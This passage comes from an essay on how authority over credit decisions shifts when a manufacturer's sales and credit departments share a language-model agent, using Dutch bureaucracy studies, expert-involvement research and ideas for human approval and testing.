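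The definitions would have treated borrowers differently. Under the original plan, CarCorp would have sent each person to the dealer most likely to lend to them. Under the cutoff, people who scored below 500 would not have reached any dealer, even if some dealers had lent to similar people before. The original plan was not clearly fairer, since it could have repeated dealers' past biases. But Passi and Barocas found that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice. The case shows how such choices come about but gives no evidence of the harm they do, because the company stopped the project before it affected anyone.

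The manufacturer's technical staff could face a similar problem with bad debt. They might have daily sales figures but learn only after 90 days that an invoice is unpaid. If they adjust the agent every week to improve its results, they will respond to growth and factory changes long before any bad debt appears. The credit department may have agreed to a 3% limit on bad debt and still have little influence on how the agent develops.

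Departments can take part in this work. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study in 2025 of a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. Three developers and the university's own teaching consultants together wrote the criteria for judging the chatbot's answers. The consultants had real influence, but they grew tired of repetitive tasks and found it hard to design criteria without knowing more about AI. When the developers could not get enough material from the consultants, they used artificially expanded data. They also used a language model to score some answers. An expert who runs out of time can therefore lose authority to the developers, even when everyone wants the expert involved.

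Shared tools may reduce the effort. *LLARS* (2026) presents software in which specialists and developers write and test prompts together. In interviews with six specialists and three developers, both groups said it had "finally enabled us to work together" instead of passing documents back and forth. The users worked on online counselling and, unlike Sales and Credit, shared a purpose. A shared workspace would at least let the credit manager see the prompt and test it on the case of a doubtful customer.

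### From front-line officials to system designers

Public agencies went through a similar change decades before language models. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces it in the Dutch system of student grants. Officials originally judged each applicant individually, with great freedom. They might estimate a shopkeeper's income when the accounts were poor, or give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for a degree.

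Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and at first stored records and printed decisions. Each automated step required staff to standardize the steps before it, so officials had less and less to judge. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms and the system handled everything else unless a student objected.

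Discretion had moved to the people who designed the system. They had to turn the law into exact rules, and they chose how to define its vague terms. For example, their version of the travel expense rules determined what students received until an administrative court rejected it. Bovens and Zouridis regard such designers as the new policy makers and ask who checks them.

The same thing happened to Dutch speeding fines. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Afterwards cameras recorded the offense and computers sent out a fixed fine. A driver who could prove that a road sign was missing could no longer get a reduction.

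Much of this was an improvement, as Bovens and Zouridis acknowledge. Owning a car or being able to sew did not affect the system's decisions, and they cite research that found decisions were of better legal quality when made with the full support of such software. But they limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed rules. Those systems applied exact rules, whereas a language-model agent can interpret "be sensible about credit" separately for each customer. Some discretion therefore returns to the individual case, but the agent, rather than an official, exercises it, and the designers may not know how.

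The students' most useful protection was the ability to object. An objection brought a person back into the case, and the court could overrule the designers' reading of the law for everyone. The manufacturer has no court for disputes between departments, so it would need something similar, such as a monthly meeting where Credit can reopen any order and have the underlying instruction changed.

### The person who asks and the person who approves

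The user who writes the task has the last chance to influence the agent before it acts. Vendors' published rules rank users below deployers, but a deployer's instructions often leave the trade-off open. Users then choose a goal through their wording, as when a sales clerk asks for "terms that will close this deal" or a credit clerk asks "how much can we safely lend this customer?" A clerk can also mention that competitors offer open credit, much like the sentence that reversed GPT-5-mini's advice, or move an instruction to a place where the model is more likely to follow it. No rule gives clerks the right to decide the firm's credit policy, but over hundreds of orders their wording may in effect set it.

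Human approval is the usual safeguard. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% of those who described how they evaluate their agents relied on people to check the results, and 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In some of the firms they interviewed, the agent suggested an action and an expert approved it. Experts have real authority in this arrangement only if they have the time and information to disagree, and the credit manager with 600 orders has neither for most of them.

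She may also take the blame. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), based on interviews with people who use AI at work, describes an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes although the AI system now has the authority to decide. Some workers could not influence, override or correct the system's output. If unpaid invoices rise, the manufacturer will ask the credit manager to explain them, because her signature is on the orders.

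She could use her 30 hours better by focusing on fewer orders. If the agent sent her only orders above a certain size, or those where two of its trial runs gave different terms, she could investigate each one properly. Somebody would still have to choose the size limit, and Credit should have a say because the limit determines which orders she never sees.

### Finding out who decides

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority in a firm by looking at whom decisions benefit, counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, or finding out whom people in the organization try to win over. They warn that a low count of overruled decisions can mislead, because subordinates may avoid proposing things they expect a superior to reject. When the subordinate is an AI agent, the count may also be low because the superior has stopped reading its proposals.

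An AI agent allows a more direct test, because the manufacturer can rerun the same decision. It could take 100 past orders, run them several times unchanged to see how much the agent's answers vary on their own, and then change one thing at a time: the model, the deployer's prompt, the measure of bad debt, or the wording of the user's request. The change that alters the terms most often shows where the conflict is being settled. If a new model alters five orders and a reworded request alters 40, the credit manager should complain to the sales office before complaining to the vendor.
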